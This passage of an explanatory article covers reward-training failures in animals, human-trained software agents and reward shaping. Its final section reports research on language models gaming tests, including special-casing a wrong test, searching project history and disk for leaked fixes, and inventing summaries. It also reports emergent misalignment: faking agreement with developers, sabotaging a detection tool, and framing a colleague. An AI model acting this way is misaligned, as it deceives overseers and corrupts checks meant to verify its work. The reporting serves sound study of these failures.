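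Marine-mammal trainers use a similar pause after an error, which they call the least reinforcing scenario. The trainer stays still and neutral for about three seconds, giving the animal no fish, attention or scolding, then offers it another chance to earn a reward. The method comes from trainers' experience, but Herrnstein's results with pigeons and the experiment with buttons support it indirectly, because the pause puts time between the mistake and the next fish.

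Pausing for three seconds after a mistake could still backfire. Epstein warned that withholding rewards can make an animal respond more forcefully and variably, provoke emotional behavior and bring back old habits, though three seconds without a fish should have much less effect than a long extinction session. Many trainers follow the pause with an easy task to keep the animal willing, and this is more likely to cause a problem. If they do it every time, the animal may learn that a mistake gets it an easier task.

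### Tasks that resist drift

Better timing and stricter rules do little for an animal that already loses food by drifting. The Brelands had more success when they changed the task. They built their dancing chicken act around scratching that they had failed to prevent. According to the University of Central Arkansas, the animals at the IQ Zoo seldom had to do anything new to them. For example, ducks naturally dabble for food with their bills, so the Brelands had a duck dabble across a guitar's strings so that it seemed to play.

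These acts are field evidence that the approach works, because the Brelands' business depended on reliable performances. But they published no comparison of natural and unnatural acts, and there is no way to tell from the successful shows how many ideas they had to abandon. Their 1961 paper, which CattleDog Publishing reprints, mentions a few other acts that may be worth avoiding. The Brelands had great difficulty getting many species to vocalize for food, and had trouble training a cow to kick. They explicitly declined to discuss how a trainer might overcome such failures.

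A behavior that suits the species also has to serve the trainer's purpose. Spectators will happily watch a chicken scratch, but a display about saving money fails if the pig roots the coins across the floor instead of taking them to the bank. In that case, the trainer has to change the reward, the object or the layout.

The Brelands put the cage back around the baseball chicken, which stopped it from chasing the ball. Rolling capsules set off the capsule chickens' grabbing, so a covered chute that hid each capsule until it stopped might have been enough to prevent the pounding. The pigeon experiments with a harmless second key and with a signal that lit the whole chamber support this kind of change to the layout. But none of those pigeons had a job to do, so the results may not fully apply to performing animals.

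The fetching piglets suggest a way to test the effect of changing the object. They carried toys and kitchen utensils toward a trainer for pieces of biscuit, a task similar to banking coins. But they got a reward for each correct response instead of every four or five, and the objects changed from session to session. Paredes-Ramos and colleagues varied the objects to get the piglets used to new shapes and textures, not to study drift. If pigs root a coin because it has come before food so many times, changing the object regularly should delay the rooting. An experimenter could have one group of pigs carry the same coins for several months while another group got new objects every week, then compare how much each group rooted. A third group could work for water instead of food.

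### Testing when nobody knows the answer

In a single-blind test, the handler doesn't know where the target is, and in a double-blind test, nobody present does. The classic argument for blind testing is the case of Clever Hans, who did well only when he could see somebody who knew the answer.

Trainers need to know the answer during most of an animal's training, since they can't reward a dog promptly if they have to ask someone else whether it is right. Lazarowski and colleagues therefore let both the handler and the trainer know where the odor was during training. In the test afterward, the handler didn't know, but the trainer, who stood nearby to click or throw the ball, still did. Hans used cues from a bystander in the same situation. The researchers thought cueing was an unlikely explanation for the difference between the groups, because the difference appeared only when the people had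 to stand back. That is a reasonable argument about the clicker, but it doesn't rule out that the trainer was giving dogs in both groups some help.

Their dogs also never searched a row of boxes without a target. If one of the five boxes always contains the odor, a dog can do well by choosing the most likely one, even when it isn't sure. A false-alert rate of 7% in that test doesn't measure how often the same dog would alert to five empty boxes. That rate could be much higher, since around half of the teams in DeChant and colleagues' experiment gave a false alert in an empty area. Trials with no target measure this directly and let a trainer reward a dog for finishing a search without alerting.

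However, according to *Calibrating canines*, too many empty searches lead dogs to search less, because they quickly learn where targets are rarer than in training. A dog that looks for explosives may go for a very long time without finding a real one, and safety rules often prevent trainers from hiding explosives where the dog works. The paper proposes teaching dogs to find an extra odor that is harmless and rare in the environment, which trainers can hide in an airport or a stadium for the dogs to find.

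Planting a target also lets the handler reward the dog accurately. Suppose a hypothetical dog checks 1,000 bags, ten of which contain explosives. It alerts to nine of those ten and mistakenly to 5% of the other 990, or about 50 bags. If the handler rewards every alert at once, about 50 of the 59 rewards are for mistakes. If the handler waits until someone has searched the bag, the reward comes too late to be of much use. When the odor is planted, someone out of the dog's sight already knows which bag contains it and can radio the handler.

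Automatic delivery removes other cues, such as a trainer leaning forward or glancing at the right box. Lazarowski and colleagues suggest that machines could eventually detect a dog's alert, score it and deliver the reward, though they worry about losing some of a skilled trainer's judgment. S19's kicks, which a switch recorded as pecks, are a good reason for that worry. Automation doesn't prevent drift either, since rats still chewed their ball bearings when an algorithm did the shaping.

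### New places and new people

An animal can learn a task perfectly in one room and fail to do it in the next. Balsam and Bondy counted this as another side effect of reward. Epstein instead called it an "engineering problem" that depends on how similar the two settings are and what the animal gets for performing in the new one. Trainers usually deal with it by practicing in many places and with several people.

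The Labradors carried over much of their training without this practice. After learning in a single room, they searched dressing rooms, offices and storage areas in a university athletics building. Sixteen of the 27 dogs that completed the search gave their trained alert at the first target without help, and on average the dogs did so at about four of the six targets. Clicker training made no significant difference to the number of alerts. Nine of the other 11 dogs visibly reacted to the first target but didn't sit, which suggests they recognized the odor before they had learned to give the alert in a new place.

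Varied practice might have helped those dogs, but the experiment had no group that trained in several places. The dogs also had the same trainer and handler throughout, so the results don't show how well they would do with strangers. A trainer who varies the setting should make sure the dog finds something in each kind of place, since dogs learn where searching isn't rewarded.

The evidence for these practices ranges from controlled comparisons to trainers' habits.

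| Practice | Failure it addresses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the animal as well as the score | Exploits and misread responses | Moderate: a few cases, some well documented |
| Define the response by form or result | Exploits | Moderate: routine in experiments, but rarely the thing they test |
| Pay by amount or quality | Exploits | Weak: arithmetic and craft knowledge |
| Use a marker | Accidental reinforcement | Mixed: mostly null results for simple tasks, one favorable trial for a precise alert |
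| Use a changeover delay | Accidental reinforcement and rewarded switching | Good: experiments with pigeons and people, though small |
| Pause neutrally after an error | Accidental reinforcement of mistakes | Weak: craft knowledge with indirect experimental support |
| Choose an act that suits the species | Drift | Moderate: years of commercial shows without a comparison group |
| Change the reward, object or layout | Drift | Moderate for layout, from pigeon experiments and the baseball cage; weak for the rest |
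| Test blind | Handler cues | Strong: controlled tests, especially with Clever Hans |
| Include trials with no target | Undetected false alerts | Strong as a test, weak as a way to reduce them |
| Plant harmless targets | Declining search | Moderate: the decline is better established than the remedy |
| Deliver rewards automatically | Handler cues | Good in laboratories, weak for working dogs |
| Vary places and people | Failure to generalize | Weak: craft knowledge |

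## People rewarding artificial agents

An artificial agent is a program that picks actions and adjusts them in response to feedback. The experimenter chooses how the agent learns. A dog trainer can't do this, or see how the dog interprets a reward. If people train two agents in the same way and only one learns the task, the difference must come from how the two programs use reward.

Researchers also had the practical goal of letting ordinary people train robots and programs much as they train pets. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) recount in *Social is special* that in early attempts, programs unlearned what people had taught them or picked up unintended behavior that their trainers failed to notice.

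### Praise for every good step

An owner who wants her dog, Fido, to follow a path to the house and keep out of the flowerbeds might give him a biscuit for each step toward the house. If Fido takes each biscuit as a sign that his last step was right, he learns to keep walking forward and eventually goes in. But if he tries to collect as many biscuits as possible, he does better to walk up to the door, turn back and walk up again, because he earns more biscuits each time he approaches.

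This loop is a positive reward cycle, a series of actions that ends where it began with a net gain in reward, so repeating it brings more reward. The dog that lifts a toy out of the crate and drops it back in has also found such a cycle.

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues used the example of Fido to ask which kind of learner people's feedback suits. They built a three-by-three grid of tiles on a computer screen. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left, and the house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The correct route follows the path and takes four steps.

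In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs take one step each, covering every possible move. After each step they set a slider between a mild electric shock (−1) and a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. People should have avoided giving the dog a net positive reward for walking in a loop if they meant their feedback as a quantity for it to collect, but loops wouldn't matter to them if they meant it as comment on each step.

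One loop goes up the path, down through the garden and back to the start. Four of its six steps, including the one out of the garden, are correct, and two are wrong. If a person praises each correct step (+0.5) and scolds each wrong one (−0.5), the dog earns 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 1 for returning to where it started. If the dog also gets a treat for entering the house (+1), it earns 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 by going straight home and 3.5 by walking the loop first.

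People's actual feedback was even more generous, and the loop earned 1.20 on average. Ho, Cushman and colleagues analyzed the experiment further in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). They checked five loops and found that 36 of the 39 people had made at least one of them profitable. They counted a loop through the garden only if the person's own answers implied that a dog would find its mix of scolding and praise worthwhile. Of the 39 people, 35 said that a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing.

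Fifteen participants rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for being on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. This second pattern makes the loops worse, because a dog can earn praise in both directions by pacing between two tiles. It also doesn't fit the idea that people use rewards to comment on whether each step was correct. The researchers suggested that these people might have been teaching the dog to stay on the path first and to reach the house later.

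Biscuits and shocks might seem like reward and punishment, and praise and scolding like comments on behavior, so Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with two new scales. One group could give only physical feedback, such as a rub or a biscuit, and another only verbal feedback. In the first group, 36 of 40 people gave feedback that contained loops yielding a net reward, as did 35 of 40 in the second.

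### When the dog exploits the loop

In shaping, animal trainers stop rewarding early steps once the animal has mastered them. People who judge each step only once can't do this, so the researchers next had people teach one dog over several days.

The researchers programmed the dog to improve on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback it got. After two perfect days, it walked the six-step loop, which still earned an average of 0.67. According to the 2015 report, 24 of 37 people made the loop profitable. In a longer version with 41 new people and seven perfect days, the loop earned 0.19, not significantly different from zero. People still rewarded the intermediate steps, but less than before. Given enough time, they tapered their rewards as a good trainer would, but not enough to make the loop clearly unprofitable.

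A third set of experiments, with 180 people in each, used agents that learned from the feedback. Four kinds of agent were designed to maximize reward. Two others treated the feedback as evidence of what the teacher wanted and inferred which behavior best explained it so far. People had ten game days to teach the whole route, and each day ended after ten steps or when the dog reached the house.

People taught all the agents to stay on the path, but they were far more successful at getting agents into the house when the agents treated feedback as evidence. The reward collectors tended to pace along the path, earning praise. The results were similar when the agents stopped making random exploratory moves. They were also similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy and people had to direct him to the bathroom while keeping him off a white carpet.

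The reward collectors could learn the task. In simulations, a teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and punished stepping into the garden or walking backward could train all six kinds. Reward collectors that were better at maximizing reward were generally harder for people to train. The most capable could plan ahead using a map of the garden, so they were quicker to exploit a loop.

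People did not cut the rewards for intermediate steps in response. In the first of these experiments, they even gave the planning agents slightly more than the agents that learned by trial and error.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment to communicate. The experiments show convincingly that people's feedback suits a learner that treats it as comment on its actions, and badly misleads one that adds it up. They are less conclusive about what people intended. Someone could mean a biscuit as an incentive and still fail to notice that four rewards and two punishments add up to a net reward. Seeing the dog pace should have alerted them, but they may well have thought a dog dawdling near the door needed more encouragement. Asking people to predict how a dog that maximizes its total reward would respond to their feedback, before they saw it move, would help show whether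 they meant to communicate or just failed to foresee the result.

The study also used no real dogs. A real dog gets tired, prefers some places to others and might want to go indoors anyway. The researchers deliberately left out such motives. Effort alone could outweigh a small net reward from pacing. The shelter puppies that got a thrown treat after getting up too soon suggest that trainers can create such loops for real animals, but nobody has shown how often animals find them.

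*Social is special* gives a reason why people can learn better by treating feedback as comment. Suppose a mentor praises a student, Allen, for writing short, clear sentences. If Allen writes that way only to earn praise, he should stop once he graduates and the mentor no longer reads his work. If he takes the praise as information about good writing, he has a reason to continue. Ho and colleagues argue that learning this way depends on working out what the teacher is trying to convey. They think this may explain why people constantly reward and punish each other while other animals seldom do.

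### The same step, praised and scolded

An agent that treats feedback as a comment still has to determine what the comment refers to. The simplest assumption is that "good" means the step was correct, so the same step should always get the same response. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

Their participants also trained a virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing a green patch. A bad dog walked straight through the green, a middling dog avoided it but took a longer detour than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest route around it. Each person saw a dog behave in one of these ways for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the longer detour, and the researchers compared how participants responded to its first step, using a scale from −50 to 50.

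The same step earned a mean of 9.8 points after bad behavior, −18.3 after middling behavior and −10.8 after good behavior. Although responses within each group had standard deviations of 20 to 25 points, the mean after bad behavior differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

People therefore seem to judge a step partly by what they have come to expect of the dog. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed to model this with the advantage function, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

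advantage of an act = value of taking the act now and then carrying on as usual − value of behaving as usual

The model of the pigeons' pecking, described earlier, compared each act with the best one available. An act's advantage instead compares it with the agent's current behavior, so the same act can have a positive advantage early in training and a negative one later. For example, if crossing the green patch is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest clean route 10 (invented values), the detour has a positive advantage while the agent usually crosses the patch and a negative one once it usually takes the shortest route.

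| The dog's usual route | Value of the usual route | Advantage of the detour | Mean feedback in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the green patch | 2 | +4 | 9.8 |
| The detour | 6 | 0 | −18.3 |
| The shortest clean route | 10 | −4 | −10.8 |

The model predicts the sign of the feedback in the first and last rows but not in the middle one, where a dog that behaved as it always had should have received no feedback. In that case, participants may have compared the dog's behavior with the ideal as well as with its past behavior, or they may have been losing patience. The advantage function therefore only roughly describes how people respond.

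The advantage captures several things that good animal trainers do. They praise an act less as the learner masters it. Suppose the shortest route is worth 10 and crossing the green is worth 2. If a dog takes the shortest route 10% of the time and otherwise crosses the green, the shortest route has an advantage of 10 − (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2) = 7.2. When the dog takes that route 90% of the time, the advantage falls to 0.8. Good trainers also reward a big improvement more than a small one. And they can reward a partial success, then stop rewarding it or even punish it once the learner can do better, which is how Skinner's trainer raised the dog's head.

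### COACH and TAMER

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method around this idea and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. An ordinary agent of this type has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected. In COACH, the trainer's feedback replaces the estimate. After each response, the program adjusts the numbers that control its choices:

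change = learning rate × feedback × (slope of the act's probability ÷ the act's probability)

The slope shows which way to adjust the numbers to make the act more likely. Positive feedback moves them that way, and negative feedback the opposite way. Dividing by the probability gives rare acts larger adjustments, which makes up for how seldom they occur.

COACH doesn't add up the praise it expects to get later, so the prospect of praise for walking forward again doesn't encourage it to walk backward. If the trainer scolds the backward step, the program becomes less likely to take it. But this protection depends on the trainer. The people who praised the dog for being anywhere on the path would strengthen steps in both directions.

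The researchers proved that the method settles on behavior that no small change would improve, if the feedback equals the advantage. A human trainer can only guess at the advantage by watching the agent, and the middle row of the table suggests that these guesses can be far from correct.

In 2009, Knox and Stone introduced an older method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which also treats feedback as comment but assumes that the comment on a given act stays the same. The program learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each possible act, then picks the act with the highest prediction. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) combined this method with a neural network that could handle images. With 15 minutes of a trainer's feedback, the program learned to play the Atari game Bowling better than humans. Several other systems that had trained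 for days scored between 35 and 70 out of 270.

TAMER ignores later feedback too, so it avoids the pacing problem. Its weakness is that it can mistake fainter praise for a lower opinion. Suppose a trainer presses the reward button many times in quick succession when a robot stays still near a ball, and the program predicts 4 for staying. It predicts 3 for moving forward. Later, the trainer gives a single press, worth 1, for staying. If the program moves its prediction halfway toward the new value, staying drops to 2.5 and the robot moves forward, although it has just received a reward for staying. (The numbers are invented.)

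MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on purpose with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely. They also trained the robot in five behaviors, using a game controller to give feedback of +1, +4 or −1. The behaviors included following a pink ball and going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. COACH learned each one in less than two minutes. TAMER learned three but failed at the two that combined simpler skills. To teach one of those two, the trainer used luring, a technique from animal training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, and then the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder.

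This comparison favors COACH more than it might seem to, because one of the researchers did all the training and used the fading and graded rewards that COACH is designed to use. A trainer who gave equal rewards throughout might have done better with TAMER. The experiment is good evidence that such training can work with a skilled trainer, but it doesn't show how well either method would work with a typical owner.

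### What people's feedback contains

Many trainers also give too much praise. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reviews earlier tests of TAMER, in which people gave more positive than negative feedback overall. In one test, 17% of participants kept praising a program that was playing Tetris terribly. The paper warns that too much praise can trap a reward-collecting agent in a loop. Treating the praise as a comment on its play, rather than as reward to collect, would not help such an agent, because it would conclude that its terrible play was right.

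Researchers often avoid these difficulties by testing their methods on simulated trainers, which calculate feedback from the task's score. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compared simulated ratings with those of eight real people, who rated recorded clips of an agent's behavior. Some people used certain rating levels for only one clip. Unlike the simulated trainers, they also often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores. The paper attributes these differences to preferences that the score misses, but the people may also have rated inconsistently. Having each person rate some clips twice would help distinguish these explanations, though eight people are too few to show much about how common either is.

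A trainer also needs to know whether the training is working. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) points out that researchers have studied this less than how agents learn. The dog that Ho and colleagues programmed improved regardless of feedback, yet all 37 people who taught it rated themselves above the midpoint of the scale as trainers, and none said that it was unresponsive. They judged its ability accurately from day to day but credited themselves with an improvement they had not caused. An animal trainer whose dog would have settled down anyway could easily make the same mistake.

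Some of the difficulty comes from using a single number to convey several kinds of information. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, distinguish evaluative feedback, which grades an act, from corrective feedback, which also indicates what the agent should have done. A scolded dog knows only that one step was wrong. A programmer can let people indicate the right step, which animal trainers mostly can't do. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a person's response may concern one action, a misunderstood goal, a general preference or how much help the person wants, and that designers should not treat these as interchangeable.

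### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Computer scientists borrowed the word "shaping" for giving an agent extra reward along the way to a distant goal. They soon ran into Fido's problem. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that they had rewarded for riding toward a goal but not penalized for riding away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point. Parr's lecture *Shaping* (2024) describes a soccer-playing agent whose designers gave it extra reward for getting to the ball. It vibrated next to the ball, touching it over and over, and never tried to score. Designers can still hint at the right direction without creating a loop that an agent can repeat for more reward.

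Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out how to prevent this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. A reward function is the rule that assigns a number to what an agent does. The designer leaves the task's own reward function alone and gives every situation, or state, a second number called its potential, written Φ, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. For each move, the agent then gets an added reward of

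γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the agent values later reward. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for nine-tenths as much. At γ = 1, the delay makes no difference, and the added reward is simply the rise in potential. Around a loop from state A to B to C and back to A, the additions are then

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

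Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the loop earns no extra reward. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the 1999 paper give a small version of the bicycle problem. Each move earns a reward of -1, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer wants to add 3 for each forward move to encourage progress.

| Reward rule | One step forward | One step back | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
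| The task's own reward | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Add 3 for each step forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Add the change in potential (3 per position) | +2 | −4 | −2 |

Under the second rule, an agent can earn reward forever by going back and forth. The third rule encourages forward movement just as much, but the rewards the designer added don't change the total for a round trip.

When γ is less than 1, the additions around a single loop need not come to zero. The result still holds, because they cancel over the agent's whole future. The first move adds γΦ(second state) − Φ(first state). The second adds γΦ(third state) − Φ(second state), and since it comes one step later, the agent multiplies it by γ. The two terms containing the second state then cancel, and so on down the line. After n moves, all that remains is

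γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

As n grows, γⁿ shrinks toward zero, so the total added reward approaches −Φ(first state). The agent can't change where it started, so this total is the same whatever it does. The additions therefore don't change the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing an action in each state. For γ = 1, Klassen adds the condition that every run eventually reaches a final state where no more reward is available.

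Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that an added reward without this form will make a worse policy look best in some tasks. Another form might still work in a particular task, but the designer would have to know something about that task to be sure. A badly chosen potential can slow the agent's learning by pointing it the wrong way at first, though Parr notes that the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same.

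*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a paper on walking robots, expresses the difference as a reward for improvement instead of for the current level. Fido's owner could use the same principle by penalizing each step back as much as she rewards each step forward, but she would have to be consistent. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), the classic guarantee applies to a potential that stays fixed during training. People's feedback changes as the learner improves, and the step that one group scored 9.8 was scored −18.3 by another. So the theorem is more useful to someone writing a reward function than to someone giving rewards by hand.

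It also applies only to exploits. The Brelands' pigs already got less food by rooting their coins than by carrying them, so there was no exploit for a designer to remove.

### A better rule for Kelly

The trainers at Gulfport rewarded Kelly the dolphin for each piece of litter, so she could get more fish by handing in one sheet of paper as many scraps. Suppose they had instead rewarded her for the net reduction in litter and gulls in the pool. Let the potential be minus the sum of the litter, counted in whole sheets, and the number of gulls on the water. With γ = 1, Kelly's reward for any act is then the fall in that sum. The table assumes that the old rule also gave her one fish per gull, as the unconfirmed story about baiting would require.

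| What Kelly does | Fish under the old rule | Change in the total | Fish under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands in a whole sheet | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Tears a sheet into ten and hands in every piece | 10 | −1 | 1 |
| Lures a gull with a fish, then hands in the gull | 1, less the bait | +1, then −1 | 0, less the bait |
| Hides a sheet under a rock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dolphin no longer gains anything by tearing up a sheet of paper, because ten tenths of a sheet earn the same reward as one whole sheet. Baiting gulls now loses her a fish, because a gull's arrival cancels the reward for removing it.

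The theorem concerns reward added to a task that already has its own, whereas Kelly's fish are her entire reward, so this example illustrates the theorem rather than applying it. If the task itself gave her no reward, the theorem would imply only that the added fish gave her no reason to prefer one way of behaving over another. The new rule does give her a reason to clean, because the pool can end the day cleaner than it began and she is rewarded for the difference. The rule uses the same cancelling as Ng and colleagues, but their guarantee does not apply to it.

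This scheme would also be awkward to run. Kelly should lose a fish when a gull lands, but a trainer can hardly take back one she has eaten. The trainer could keep a tally and withhold the next fish Kelly earns, but she would then bring in a sheet of paper and get nothing for it, which would discourage cleaning more directly than baiting. Visitors cause a similar problem. If they drop ten things while she removes ten, the total doesn't change and she gets no fish. The trainers would have to count what falls in and exclude it, which would be difficult, because in Gulfport they didn't discover what was under the rocks until they drained the pool.

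The rule also wouldn't stop Kelly from storing litter, since with γ = 1 she would earn as much for a late delivery as for a prompt one. To get the litter out sooner, the trainers would have to reward prompt delivery more and would need a way to tell when each piece fell into the pool.

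## Trainers' practices applied to language models

Kelly's trainers could count the litter she handed in but couldn't see what she had hidden under the rocks. Companies that train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, have a similar problem because they also reward what they can check.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make it useful. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes, so that answers with high scores, or rewards, become more likely. The rewards can come from a reward model, a second program that learns to imitate people's judgments of sample answers, or from an automatic check, such as tests that a piece of code has to pass.

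### One wrong test

Suppose a task calls for a program that adds up a list of numbers. One test requires 3 for the list [1, 2], and another requires 8 for [4, 4]. A third mistakenly requires 8 for [2, 5], so a correct program fails it. A program that returns 8 for [2, 5] and adds up every other list correctly passes all three. If only a perfect score earns a reward, this exploit earns it and the correct program does not.

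In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models real programming problems, each of which had one wrong test. A model had three tries at a problem, and after each try it saw what the tests expected.

During training, a trick like this can take over quickly. One common method has the model attempt the same problem several times, then strengthens or weakens each attempt according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. With eight attempts at the addition problem, a reward of 1 for passing every test and no further scaling, the adjustments are:

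| Attempts that hack | Average reward | Adjustment to a hack | Adjustment to an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none to adjust | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none to adjust |

The adjustments serve the same purpose as a trainer's feedback in COACH. If no attempt hacks, the model learns nothing from the problem, much as the pigeon S19 never learned that pecking was quicker. If only one attempt hacks, that hack is strongly reinforced. Once every attempt hacks, learning stops again. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports this pattern in its training runs, where models that discovered the hacks ended up using them nearly 100% of the time and then stopped changing.

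### How often models hack

Estimates depend heavily on what researchers count. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested eight situations, five of which involved no coding. In one, a customer service model had to send each customer a link for rating it, and the researchers checked whether it left out the link more often when the customer was angry. In another, one of the articles the model had to summarize was missing, and the check would accept an invented summary in the right format. Every leading model they tested exploited most of the situations at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models least often.

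The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The rate of exploits rose in every pair, by 32% to 170%. (A 170% increase would raise a rate from 10% to 27%.) The average increase was about 300% in the coding situations and 43% in the others. This is good evidence that the training makes hacking more common, because the second model in each pair came from the first. But some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them. The researchers also can't say whether the training rewarded hacks or only taught a style of reasoning that leads to them.

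These models are now fairly old, as are most of those in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), where exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, November 2026) reports on nine more recent models. Each attempted 20 hard repair jobs from three large software projects, three times. Gui had blocked the network and removed the later versions of the code that contained the real fixes, so there was no answer to find. Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 looked for one anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. They searched the project's history, then its deleted records, then the rest of the disk.

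Gui calls the searching a shortcut the models learned in training environments that did leak the answer. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary the models' training, so it can't confirm this explanation. It is also debatable how much of the searching was cheating, since an engineer with the same job might reasonably check whether a newer version already had the fix.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that during training in a large group of coding environments, the model cheated and was rewarded for it in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts to cheat were far more common. In the environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, an automatic classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes for every model, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest. These figures are hard to reconcile with Gui's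 conclusion that recent Claude models no longer have the problem, though the classifier may flag searches that Gui would accept as ordinary work.

Training may not stop a model from trying to cheat, even when cheating rarely works, because the failed tries don't reduce its reward. In an invented example, a model searches for a leaked answer in a quarter of its attempts at a problem and never finds one. It then solves the problem honestly 60% of the time, as often as when it doesn't search, so the contingency strength of searching is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Training strengthens the search when the attempt succeeds and weakens it when the attempt fails, and on average the two effects cancel. A rat might drop a useless act to save effort, but dropping the search doesn't raise a model's reward unless its developers penalize wasted steps.

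### What else a hacking model learns

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary that reprints the abstract, describes the experiment. The researchers told a pretrained model about some hacks, through documents or a prompt, and trained it in coding environments that Anthropic actually used, where it learned to hack, as expected.

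At the same point in training, it began to do things nobody had rewarded. It reasoned about malicious goals, cooperated with people who had bad intentions and faked agreement with its developers' aims. When the researchers had it work on the code for their study, it deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting its misbehavior. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to general bad behavior.

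Any of three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, making the model's safety training more varied, or telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. Safety training using only ordinary chat conversations fixed the model's behavior in chats but not when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. Deleting hacking episodes from the training data didn't help. Letting hacks succeed only half the time cut the damage roughly in half.

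Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result on a smaller scale. They trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with wrong tests and gave it hints about the hacks. They then tested it in other situations, including one where it could frame a human colleague for a legal violation to get its employer to expand the AI trading program. The model became clearly more misaligned in the runs where it learned to hack, but not in the others. They also cite *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), in which models that learned from demonstrations of hacking became misaligned too.

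Other replications found less misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found low rates of misalignment on all but one test. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found no egregious misalignment when training used only RL. Reward hacking does lead to other misalignment, but how much seems to depend a lot on the model and on how it learned about the hacks.

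Milder forms of spread may be more common. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%, even though nobody had rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

### Ideas from a rat laboratory

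A neuroscientist who has trained rats and mice for 20 years has suggested laboratory training practices that developers of language models might adopt. The neuroscientist first assumed that a model keeps learning from its users after release, but corrected this after readers objected. A released model's weights generally stay fixed, so it can't lose its training the way a puppy can lose its manners in a home where nobody enforces them. However, a later stage of a model's training can undo an earlier one.

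That risk matters for the neuroscientist's favorite suggestion, which is to start early. Newly weaned rats learn arbitrary tasks more quickly and reliably than adult rats. Developers might therefore reward good behavior as soon as a model shows any, and return to it throughout training.

The results so far are mostly discouraging. Jose and Stastny describe a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, who added material about good AI behavior in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The benefits often disappeared after further training and didn't carry over to more realistic tests. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* cites slightly more encouraging work, suggesting that some motives instilled in pretraining survive. Midtraining is an inexact test of the proposal because the model has already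 read most of what it will ever read, which makes it closer to an adult rat than a pup. The comparison with pups may not hold either, since the neuroscientist suspects that young mammals learn easily because evolution keeps their brains adaptable while they depend on their parents.

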